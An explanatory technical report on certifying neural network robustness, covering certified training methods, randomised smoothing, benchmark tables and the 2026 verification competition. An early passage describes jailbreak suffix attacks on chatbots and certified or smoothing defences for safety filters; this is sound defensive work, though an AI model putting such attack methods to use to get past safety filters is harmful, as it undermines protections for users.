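These arguments apply to models of any size, since they only require running the model. But they require thousands of runs per message, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. The model also has to recognise the right answer from about a tenth of the words, which may be almost nothing in a short message.

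A more basic objection is that counting changed words is a poor measure of how much a text has changed, much as pixel distance is for a rotated image. When inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, a classifier certified against any one-word insertion must still give both versions the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. A paraphrase can keep the meaning but change nearly every word, so the certificate does not cover it.

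*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies Gaussian smoothing to a classifier that uses a language model to detect intrusions in network traffic. The method adds noise to numerical features of the traffic, so the certificate is an ordinary l2 one and doesn't cover changes to text. In every test, accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy, in one case by about 30 percentage points. This result only weakly supports the certificates, because the attacks were designed against a different model and limited in l-infinity distance rather than l2.

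Chatbots raise a further problem because they produce long texts instead of choosing from a short list of classes. A certificate needs a definite property to preserve, such as a safety filter's decision to block a request. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. The filter can check the prompt as received and with the last 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 tokens removed, and block it if any version looks harmful. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, it will block the prompt whichever tokens were added.

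This guarantee is again deterministic, but the extra checks make harmless prompts more likely to be blocked. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are similar. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise in the first place, for example because it has been reworded.

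In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) presents SmoothLLM as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot produce objectionable content). SmoothLLM also uses randomness and several runs of the model, but Robey measures its benefit, even with as few as two runs, by how often attacks still succeed, and a low success rate against known attacks is not a certificate.

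## How much accuracy can be certified on standard tests?

The share of test images that a verifier can prove safe depends on the verifier, but even more on how the network was trained. The benchmark in the SoK shows this by running the same verifiers on networks trained in two different ways.

### The SoK's taxonomy and toolbox

Li and colleagues sort verifiers by whether they are complete, whether their guarantee is deterministic or probabilistic, what kind of network they need, and what technique they use. They class Reluplex, for instance, as complete and deterministic, and randomised smoothing as incomplete and probabilistic. Nobody had yet built a verifier that was both complete and probabilistic.

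Training methods can be grouped by the verifier each one helps. Some add a penalty to the training objective. One penalty that helps exact solvers is −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. The product l·u is negative when the neuron is unstable, and the penalty falls as the product rises, so training pushes neurons towards being always active or always inactive. Other methods train on a verifier's bound directly, or add noise to the training images to prepare a network for smoothing.

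The toolbox, which Li and colleagues call VeriGauge, gives the methods a common interface and uses the original developers' code where that is available.

### The same verifiers on two kinds of network

The latest version of the SoK, from April 2023, includes the benchmark's results for CIFAR-10; the MNIST results are on its website. To test the deterministic verifiers, Li and colleagues took seven network designs, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons, and trained each design twice. They used adversarial training, which attacks the training images and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly, and CROWN-IBP, which minimises a bound computed by a verifier. Both methods trained for robustness within an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

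Each verifier then ran on the same 100 test images at that radius, with a limit of 60 seconds per image, and a timeout counted as a failure. For 14 networks, this takes at most about a day per verifier. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps provided the upper bound.

The table shows three of the seven designs. Since there are 100 images, each figure is both a percentage and a number of images:

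| | 50 neurons, trained on attacks | 50 neurons, trained on bounds | Small convolutional, trained on attacks | Small convolutional, trained on bounds | Largest, trained on attacks | Largest, trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 33 | 31 | 44 | 46 | 66 | 46 |
| Correct under attack | 22 | 28 | 34 | 34 | 41 | 31 |
| Certified by mixed-integer solver | 19 | 27 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
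| Certified by DeepPoly | 15 | 27 | 8 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified by intervals | 0 | 27 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 28 |

The largest network trained on attacks is the most accurate in the table. The attack failed on 41 of its images, but none of the 17 verifiers in the benchmark could certify any image for this network. A network of the same design trained on bounds classified 20 fewer unaltered images correctly, but 28 of its images could be certified with interval arithmetic, nearly the loosest method in the SoK's ranking.

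On the smallest network trained on attacks, the exact solver certifies the most images and intervals the fewest, as expected. On large networks trained on bounds, this order can reverse. On one mid-sized network trained on bounds, intervals certified 35 images and CROWN certified 20. The running example showed how this can happen. At radius 0.6, the lines with a lower slope of 1 gave a bound of −0.2, which is looser than the −0.1 that intervals gave.

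A verifier can also score zero in this benchmark because it is too slow. The two semidefinite verifiers certified nothing, even on the network with 50 neurons. Li and colleagues report that such methods take several hours to a day on a network of about a thousand neurons, so results under a 60-second limit are weak evidence of how tight their bounds are.

For the small convolutional network trained on bounds, the best verifiers certify 34 of the 100 images, and 34 are still classified correctly under attack. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore exactly 34%.

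Training matters just as much for smoothed networks. Li and colleagues used the same method to certify several versions of a 110-layer network on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.5. Ordinary training on noisy images gave a certified accuracy of 43.2%. Adding adversarial training raised it to 57.8%, and pretraining raised it again to 62.6%.

### Training on a bound

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training images. The usual loss for one image is

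loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)),

where m_j is the margin over rival class j and the sum runs over all rivals. In the example network, the margin at (0, 1) is 1.1, so the loss is about 0.29. Larger margins bring it closer to zero.

Ideally, robust training would minimize the loss at the worst point of the perturbation region. Finding that point is as hard as exact verification, so every practical method approximates the worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point an attack can find, which is a lower bound, while certified training computes an upper bound from a verifier's bound on the margins.

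The interval version is the simplest. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, write it as

interval loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(upper_j − lower_y)),

where upper_j is the highest score that interval arithmetic allows for rival j, and lower_y is the lowest score it allows for the correct class.

At radius 0.6, the smallest margin in the example network is 0.1, which an attack finds by moving down and to the left from (0, 1). The worst-case loss is therefore about 0.64. The interval bound on the margin is −0.1, so the interval loss is about 0.74.

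The interval loss is a formula in the weights, so a computer can calculate how to change each weight to reduce it. Write score B as ReLU(a·x1 − b·x2), where a and b both start at 1. Its highest value in the region is 0.6a − 0.4b, which is 0.2 at the start. To reduce this value, the computer lowers a and raises b in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. One step takes a to 0.85 and b to 1.1. The highest value of score B falls to 0.07, which raises the bound on the margin from −0.1 to 0.03. Because the bound is now positive, interval arithmetic can certify the input.

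The step can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose a member of class B lies at (2, −0.1). The original network classifies it correctly, with scores of 2.0 for A and 2.1 for B. After the step, the score for B drops to 1.81, so the network misclassifies the input. Training on many images balances such effects against each other, but networks trained on bounds generally still lose some ordinary accuracy.

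### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

In experiments, looser bounds have made better training objectives than tighter ones, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. Li and colleagues report that training on intervals, the loosest relaxation, achieves almost the highest certified accuracy, and they describe the reason as an open question.

The leading conjecture is that tighter bounds change less smoothly as the weights change. For example, one rule gives a neuron's lower line a slope of 1 if its input range is mostly positive and 0 otherwise. If the range is [−1, 1.01], the slope is 1 and the lowest allowed output is −1. If a small change in the weights shifts the range to [−1.01, 1], the slope becomes 0 and the lowest allowed output jumps to 0. Gradient-based training works poorly with such jumps. The interval bounds on the same neuron's output barely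 change, from [0, 1.01] to [0, 1].

Another explanation is that interval training brings the interval bounds closer to the network's true range of outputs, while training on other relaxations does not. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence for this. The 20-layer network of sums and differences suggests a reason. Its later layers cancel what earlier ones add, but interval bounds don't account for this cancellation. Weights that depend on it therefore get a high interval loss, and training moves away from them. The resulting network is easy to certify with intervals, but it has fewer ways to fit the data.

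Intervals also take little computation, about as much as running the network a few times, which matters when training repeats the calculation for every image in every round.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on intervals alone restricts the network more than necessary, so recent methods combine it with attacks. SABR first looks for an adversarial example in the perturbation region, then computes the interval loss on a small box around that point. If the region has radius ε and the box has radius τ, the attack searches only within radius ε − τ of the original input, so the box fits inside the region.

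With ε = 0.6 and τ = 0.1 in the example network, an attack limited to radius 0.5 moves the input from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). In the small box around that point, x1 + x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and x1 − x2 is at most −0.8, so score A is at least 0.1 and score B is 0. The interval bound on the margin is therefore 0.1, which happens to equal the true minimum for the whole region. Intervals over the whole region gave a bound of −0.1.

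The small box may miss the worst point, and the SABR loss can then be lower than the true worst-case loss. Any certificate is still valid, because the verifier checks the trained network over the full region and its proof does not depend on the training method.

TAPS divides the network instead of the region, training the early layers with interval bounds and the later ones with attacks. Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss, which offsets some of the overestimate from the intervals. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss.

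AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues propose, changes the attack part of that average. They first train one network on attacks alone, called the teacher. A second network of the same design, the student, then learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones. The full loss is

(1 − α) × (difference from the teacher's probabilities) + α × (interval loss).

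The first term sets a finite target for the margin. If the teacher assigns 80% probability to the correct class and 10% to a rival, the term is lowest when the student's margin over that rival is ln 8, or about 2.1. The usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, though they do not test that explanation separately.

On Tiny ImageNet, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005, which weakens the interval term, steadily raised accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak for the verifier to prove the network's robustness.

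Xu and Singh apply certified training to networks that will later be compressed to fit a small device. Rounding weights to multiples of q moves each weight by at most q/2, so they train against the worst change of about that size. For pruning, which removes weights, they average the loss over the full network and its pruned versions. Compressed networks trained this way are more likely to pass verification, but each still needs its own proof.

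### Certified accuracy in 2026

The next table gives AD-CERT's June 2026 results and those of the teachers, in per cent. All the networks have seven layers, and the radii are in the l-infinity norm. The figures for accuracy under attack come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and those for certified accuracy come from α,β-CROWN.

| Data set and radius | Student: unaltered | Student: attacked | Student: certified | Teacher: unaltered | Teacher: attacked |
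|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 99.47 | 98.97 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 99.43 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 88.67 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 73.55 | 41.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 46.78 | 33.16 |

The rows are not directly comparable because both the task and the radius change. The larger MNIST radius, 0.3, is almost ten times 8/255. Certification is still possible at that radius because the digit images consist mostly of nearly black and nearly white pixels, which stay distinguishable when each moves by 0.3. The Tiny ImageNet figure looks low for the smallest radius in the table, but that data set has 200 classes and the network classifies only 40% of the unaltered images correctly.

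Attacked and certified accuracy are close for every student network. At 8/255 they differ by 0.85 percentage points, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most that much. The largest gap is 3.31 points, at 2/255, so the verifier is no longer the main obstacle to higher certified accuracy on these networks.

Most of the accuracy loss comes from making the network provable. At 8/255, the student's accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's on unaltered images and about 5 points below it under attack. Li and colleagues put the accuracy of the best defences without certificates at more than 65% under strong attacks on CIFAR-10, nearly twice the student's certified accuracy.

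Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The sample is small, and ten failures in a row would not be surprising even if the verifier could certify a fifth of all images. But the result fits the SoK's finding that large networks are very hard to certify when they are trained only with adversarial training.

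### The record at 8/255

In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where SortNet leads with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% accuracy on unaltered images. The best result at this radius was already about 40% in the SoK, so the methods compared had made almost no progress on it in more than three years. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this setting from its list of recent gains in ReLU networks, on the grounds that methods based on Lipschitz constants clearly lead there.

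SortNet does not use ordinary ReLU layers. Its design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l-infinity norm. A simpler design of the same kind, which Li and colleagues describe, has neurons that output

(the largest difference between any input and its stored weight) + (a constant).

If every input moves by at most ε, that largest difference also moves by at most ε. The same holds for every later layer, including the scores. The correct score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so any image with a margin above 2ε is safe. Checking this takes one run of the network, with no search and no loss from relaxation between layers.

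SortNet has an advantage only at the larger radius. At 2/255, it certifies 56.94%, about 8 points less than AD-CERT, and on Tiny ImageNet it is 10 points behind.

Smoothing is also competitive at small radii on CIFAR-10. In the SoK's benchmark, a smoothed network reached 65.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, almost the same as AD-CERT, but only 25.4% at 8/255. These results cover 500 images, and their certificates are probabilistic.

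### How much progress the figures represent

The history of these records is hard to interpret because researchers have often compared methods unfairly. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) point out in *CTBench* that papers used different training schedules and verifiers, and did not tune the methods' settings enough. When they tuned every method carefully under the same conditions, almost all of them beat their own published results, by about as much as the gain typically reported for a new algorithm. Some reported advances may therefore have been due to better tuning.

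Melis and colleagues use the retuned figures where they exist. For CIFAR-10 they are as follows, in per cent:

| Method | 2/255: unaltered | 2/255: certified | 8/255: unaltered | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

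At the smaller radius, adding attacks to training raised certified accuracy by 7.6 points over intervals alone, and methods since SABR have added another 1.5. At the larger radius, certified accuracy has barely changed, and the newer methods mainly recover about 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy rose more on Tiny ImageNet, from 19.82% with intervals alone to 28.19%.

Certified accuracy on MNIST has little room to improve. At radius 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 98.53% and the next-best method reaches 98.52%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

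### Reading a table of certified accuracies

The precision of a certified accuracy figure depends on the number of test images. If a verifier certifies 60 of 100 randomly chosen images, the share among all such images could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. The SoK's 28% for its largest network has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, and a result of 0 out of 100 is still compatible with a share of up to 3%.

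Recent work usually covers the whole test set. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses all 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which reduces the margin of error to 1 point or less. It needed far more computing power than the SoK did. Its exact verification ran on a cluster whose machines each have four high-end graphics processors, while the SoK's benchmark used a single modest one.

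Testing two verifiers on the same network and images gives a more precise comparison, because the choice of images affects both equally. If one certifies 35 images and the other 20, the first is clearly better on those images, but a difference of one or two images could easily disappear with another sample.

Accuracy under attack helps show whether low certified accuracy comes from a fragile network or a weak proof. The SoK's largest network trained on bounds has 28% certified accuracy and 31% accuracy under attack, so the limit is the network itself. The copy trained on attacks has 0% and 41%, so its robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures.

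This can affect which network looks more robust. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. With the same teacher and settings at 2/255, AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%), but CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%). Robust accuracy is therefore between 65.20% and 68.38% for the AD-CERT network and between 59.80% and 69.97% for the CC-Dist network, so either could be more robust. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might help CC-Dist, whose developers had reported a certified accuracy of 64.60%.

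## How do DeepTest, the SoK, Reluplex and current verifiers compare?

Only some of these tools do the same job. DeepTest looks for failures but cannot prove that there are none. Reluplex determines exactly whether a property holds, if it has enough time. Bound-based verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check the same kind of property, but they settle many cases with fast bounds and search only when the bounds are inconclusive. Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote of a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input, rather than the network itself. The SoK has no column in the table because it compares verifiers and does not check a user's network.

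| | DeepTest | Reluplex | α,β-CROWN | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Running the network, plus neuron outputs for coverage | Weights | Weights | Running the network |
| Question answered | Does the network steer wrongly on any altered image tried? | Does any input in the region violate the property? | The same as Reluplex | Can any change within a radius alter the vote? |
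| Meaning of "yes, it passed" | No failure found so far | Proof for the whole region | Proof for the whole region | Proof about the vote, with a small stated chance of error |
| Meaning of "no" | A suspected failure, which a person should check | An input that violates the property | An input that violates the property | No certificate; the input may still be safe |
| Changes covered | Rain, fog, blur, rotation and other image effects | Any region that linear constraints describe | Mainly l-infinity regions, also l2 and others | Mainly l2; other changes need other noise |
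| Largest networks handled | Three steering networks, with no limit in principle | 300 ReLUs in the aircraft tests | 138 million parameters for selected changes, far fewer at the usual radii | 857 million parameters (denoiser plus classifier) |
| Typical time | One run of the network per image | Seconds to two days per query | Seconds to minutes, days for the hardest proofs | About two minutes per ImageNet photograph on a 2018 graphics card |

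Reluplex and α,β-CROWN can also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

### Exact answers and fast bounds

"Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks" (2018), which introduced the early linear-bound method Fast-Lin, compared it with Reluplex on digit networks small enough for both. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times as fast, but the radii it certified were only a third to a half of the exact ones. The difference matters only if the user needs a larger radius than Fast-Lin can certify. For example, if the exact safe radius is 0.08 and Fast-Lin certifies 0.03, that is enough for a requirement of 0.02 but not for one of 0.05.

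On small networks, verifiers can now be both fast and exact. Reluplex took about ten days to run its queries on the aircraft networks and left five undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports results for a somewhat larger set of 186 queries on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT (from the French research institute CEA-List) and Vibecheck (from Stony Brook University) each solved all 186. PyRAT took between 1 and 3 seconds on each of the first 45, not counting its start-up time. Part of the speedup comes from newer hardware, since all three tools had a graphics processor.

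Rankings don't always show that verifiers succeed on different problems. On the fully connected networks of the 2022 competition, the tools nnenum and PeregriNN both did well, but each solved many problems that the other did not. Similarly, in 2026, on 50 problems built from the aircraft networks, PyRAT proved 40 properties and found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found four.

This matters less among the best verifiers than it used to. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of those problems, and on 22 of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026 it solved at least as many problems as any other tool. A second verifier will probably add few new proofs for a user who already runs α,β-CROWN, but it is still useful as an independent check because verifiers contain bugs.

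### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, grew out of a workshop in 2019 and has run every year since 2020. Its latest results, from July 2026, cover 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows seven of the tools:

| Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
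| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time or stops without an answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores on the 24 benchmarks.

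Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. But a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero, which limits the penalty. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, solved 963 of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers and gave 86 answers that the organisers rejected. It scored zero on that benchmark, and more rejected answers would not have lowered its score. Without its penalties, NeuralSAT would have come third overall instead of fourth.

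Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including the slope adjustment of α-CROWN, with its own branch-and-bound solver. The competition found no errors in its 3,108 main-track answers. This is encouraging for code that an AI model largely wrote, though the competition can catch only some kinds of error.

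SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs projected gradient descent and then α-CROWN, without branching. It solved 46% of the problems, which gives a baseline for the other verifiers. On a set of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150, so that benchmark no longer separates good verifiers from simple ones. On a set of networks chosen because they are hard to verify, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems.

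### The 2025 result and the trouble with rounding

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and scored right and wrong answers the same way as the 2026 competition. Kaulen and colleagues report scores of 1,566.9 out of 1,600 for α,β-CROWN, 1,430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1,228.4 for PyRAT. These scores can't be compared directly with those of 2026 because they depend on the number of benchmarks and on which other tools take part.

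SobolBox gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers in 2025, NeuralSAT gave 5, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, gave 2. In these counts, a counterexample is valid only if the network gives the forbidden output when the organisers run it on their own computer. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. In the running example, the two scores tie at (0.05, −0.05), so a tiny rounding difference near that point could change the answer from A to B.

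Kaulen and colleagues therefore recounted, accepting counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. The number of wrong answers across all tools rose from 62 to 495, and SobolBox gave 437 of them. All 433 additional errors were "safe" verdicts that the strict rule had counted as correct. The strict rule can reject a real counterexample because of rounding, but the tolerant rule slightly changes the problem, so it can mark a tool wrong for a valid proof.

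In 2026 the organisers tried a compromise. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers compute the network's output in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and every tool that answered "safe" loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

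As a result, two opposite answers can both earn points. One benchmark in the secondary track has 50 problems about a car's adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them without a penalty, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, the scoring must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one problem.

### Problems with answers known in advance

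For most problems, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. The organisers put the burden of proof on whoever claims a violation, so a false "safe" verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The count of wrong answers also includes invalid counterexamples, which are less serious because they waste the user's time, whereas a false proof could let a dangerous network into service. Agate, a prototype, had 955 wrong answers in 2026, and its developer reports that a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid.

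Two benchmarks address this problem. One, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 logical formulas encoded as networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the designer knows which. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright (from the University of Kent) got all 100 right. CORA got 99 right and one wrong.

SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025 every problem had a counterexample, so a "safe" verdict probably meant a bug in the verifier. The 2026 version has 60 problems, some of them safe. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. α,β-CROWN solved 59 problems and Vibecheck 53, but α,β-CROWN lost first place on the benchmark because it gave one wrong answer, its only one in the main track.

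The scoring does not yet use the known answers to these benchmarks, though in both years the organisers listed doing so as an idea for the future. Even here, a false proof may therefore go unpenalised if no tool finds the hidden counterexample.

A benchmark of small vision transformers (image classifiers built on the same design as language models) shows how a verifier's score can mislead. Its designers removed nearly all the images for which an attack had found an adversarial example. The verifier ACT returned "safe" on all 200 problems and scored 100, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. ACT may have found 200 valid proofs, but a program that always printed "safe" would have got the same score. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave 10 wrong answers, and on CIFAR-100 networks it proved only 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's score on this benchmark is therefore not a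 reliable basis for choosing a verifier for vision transformers.

### What a score leaves out

A score of 100 means that no other tool did better on that benchmark, so a high-scoring tool may still be unable to certify the reader's own network. α,β-CROWN got 100 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers by finding 36 counterexamples in 45 problems, and no tool proved any property there. The benchmarks also carry equal weight, so 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems count as much as the 1,080 about sentences.

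The share of problems solved is not certified accuracy either, because the designers choose which problems to include. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems on CIFAR-100, but the designers had made the test harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the result is a poor guide to performance on an average image. The teams that enter tools also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on those for the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, alone or with others. Other teams proposed benchmarks too, so this is not evidence of unfairness, but a user's network may differ from all those in the benchmarks.

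The size of a verified network can also be misleading, because even a huge network is easy to verify when the allowed change is small enough that most neurons are stable. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allow a change to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 colour values. These proofs don't mean that VGG16 has certificates at 8/255.

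A tool's overall rank is also a poor guide to its performance on any one kind of network. On a benchmark about the stability of a small drone's controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties, while PyRAT, third overall, proved none. nnenum, which came eleventh, solved every problem on networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, so it could not enter many of the benchmarks.

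Most teams also tune their tools for the competition, so a newcomer who runs a verifier with its default settings may get worse results. The organisers list less tuning as a goal for later years, and NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs none. The most reliable way for users to find out how well a verifier will work for them is to run two or three on a sample of their own problems, with a time limit that suits them. Since 2026 the organisers have made this easier by publishing the competition platform, which anyone can install on their own server.

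The SoK's benchmark is a useful complement because it reports certified accuracy. Its results date from 2023, so it is a better guide to families of methods than to particular tools.

### A small controller

A complete verifier is the right choice for checking a network like those for aircraft collision avoidance, with five inputs and a few hundred ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both solved every such problem in 2026. Marabou is an alternative for properties that involve several copies of the network. At this size, every question should get an answer, so if the verifier times out, it makes sense to divide the input region into smaller pieces and try again.

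The company should ask its supplier for:

- the network file and the properties in a form that a verifier can read, so that somebody else can repeat the run;
- the result for every property, with timeouts listed separately, and an input for each violation;
- the verdict of a second verifier that does not share code with the first.

The last request has a limitation, because several tools build on the same library. For instance, SuperSimple uses the bound-computation library behind α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could lead both tools to the same false proof.

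A better safeguard is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and prove that it is sound. The user then has to trust only the checker, however complicated the verifier is. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though its organisers call them a long-term goal. A buyer can already ask for one, since Marabou can produce them.

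The company also needs evidence about the software that will run on the device. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verification techniques cannot rule out faults in the code itself. The paper provides 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tries eight general software verifiers on them. A controller with a few hundred neurons is well within that size.

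Proving a property of a single decision doesn't show how the aircraft will behave over a minute of flight. To verify behavior over time, the engineers have to model the network together with the system it controls, which tools such as CORA and NNV can do.

### A mid-sized image classifier

For a classifier with a few million parameters, the most important choice is how to train it. If the owner can still retrain the network, the best plan is to train it on bounds, or on a mixture of bounds and attacks, and then verify it with α,β-CROWN or a similar tool. If the weights are fixed and were not trained for verification, even the best verifier may prove almost nothing at the usual radii. Smoothing with a denoiser then gives an l2 certificate without retraining, if the owner can accept a slower classifier and a probabilistic guarantee.

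The evidence to ask for is certified accuracy at a stated norm and radius, along with accuracy on unaltered images and under a strong attack. All of these figures should come from the same network and the same test images. The number of images on which the verifier ran out of time matters too. Here are two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 competition report, both at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. For each of 10,000 images, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds:

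| | Certified | Timed out | Certified if every timeout were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard seven-layer network | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider version | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

A buyer who needs a proof today should choose the standard network, although the wider one might turn out to be more robust.

If the classifier will be used outdoors, the owner should also test it with rain, fog and rotation, as DeepTest does, because a certificate at 2/255 does not cover them. Testers can skip neuron coverage and spend the time on more images or on a direct search for failures.

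### A model behind an interface

A customer who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers cannot run Reluplex or α,β-CROWN, but can search for failures. SobolBox does this by spreading test points evenly over the allowed region, then moving from the most promising ones towards the extremes of the output. It gave the right answer on all 32 two-input problems in one 2026 benchmark. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, it found 203 counterexamples, while SuperSimple's attack, which uses the weights to compute gradients, found 662 on the same problems. So a failed search by queries alone is weak evidence of robustness for anything larger than a small controller.

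SobolBox also returns "safe" when the observed output range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". A customer can use them to decide where to look next, but they are not certificates.

Smoothing is the only method in the table that can produce a certificate from queries, and it needs the interface to return only the winning class. But it may be too expensive. At a tenth of a cent per query, certifying one input with 100,000 copies would cost $100. The customer may also have to put a denoiser in front of the model, and anyone who uses the interface directly has no protection.

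If a provider offers a smoothed service, the customer should ask for the noise level, the number of copies, the permitted error probability, the norm and radius, and how often the service abstains. If the provider claims a proof about the model itself, the customer can ask for an independent laboratory to run a verifier on the weights under a confidentiality agreement. In either case, the evidence must identify the exact model version, and the provider should agree to announce any replacement, because the interface may look the same after the model changes.

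## When can a valid certificate mislead?

A network can fail inside its certified region even when the proof is correct and applies to the right model version. Most verifiers analyze the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of nearly every addition and multiplication.

Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal ones. Above 16,777,216 (2^24) this format can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose someone builds the example network so that it computes score A, from left to right, as

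ReLU(x1 + x2) + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 0.1.

In exact arithmetic, the large numbers cancel and the network is still safe within distance 1 of (0, 1). In single precision, the addition rounds away any ReLU output of 1 or less. At (0.8, 0.1), this reduces score A from 1.0 to 0.1, below score B of 0.7, so the network outputs B. It still outputs A at (0, 1), so testing that point doesn't reveal the error. Double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, makes the error negligible.

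### False certificates for ordinary networks

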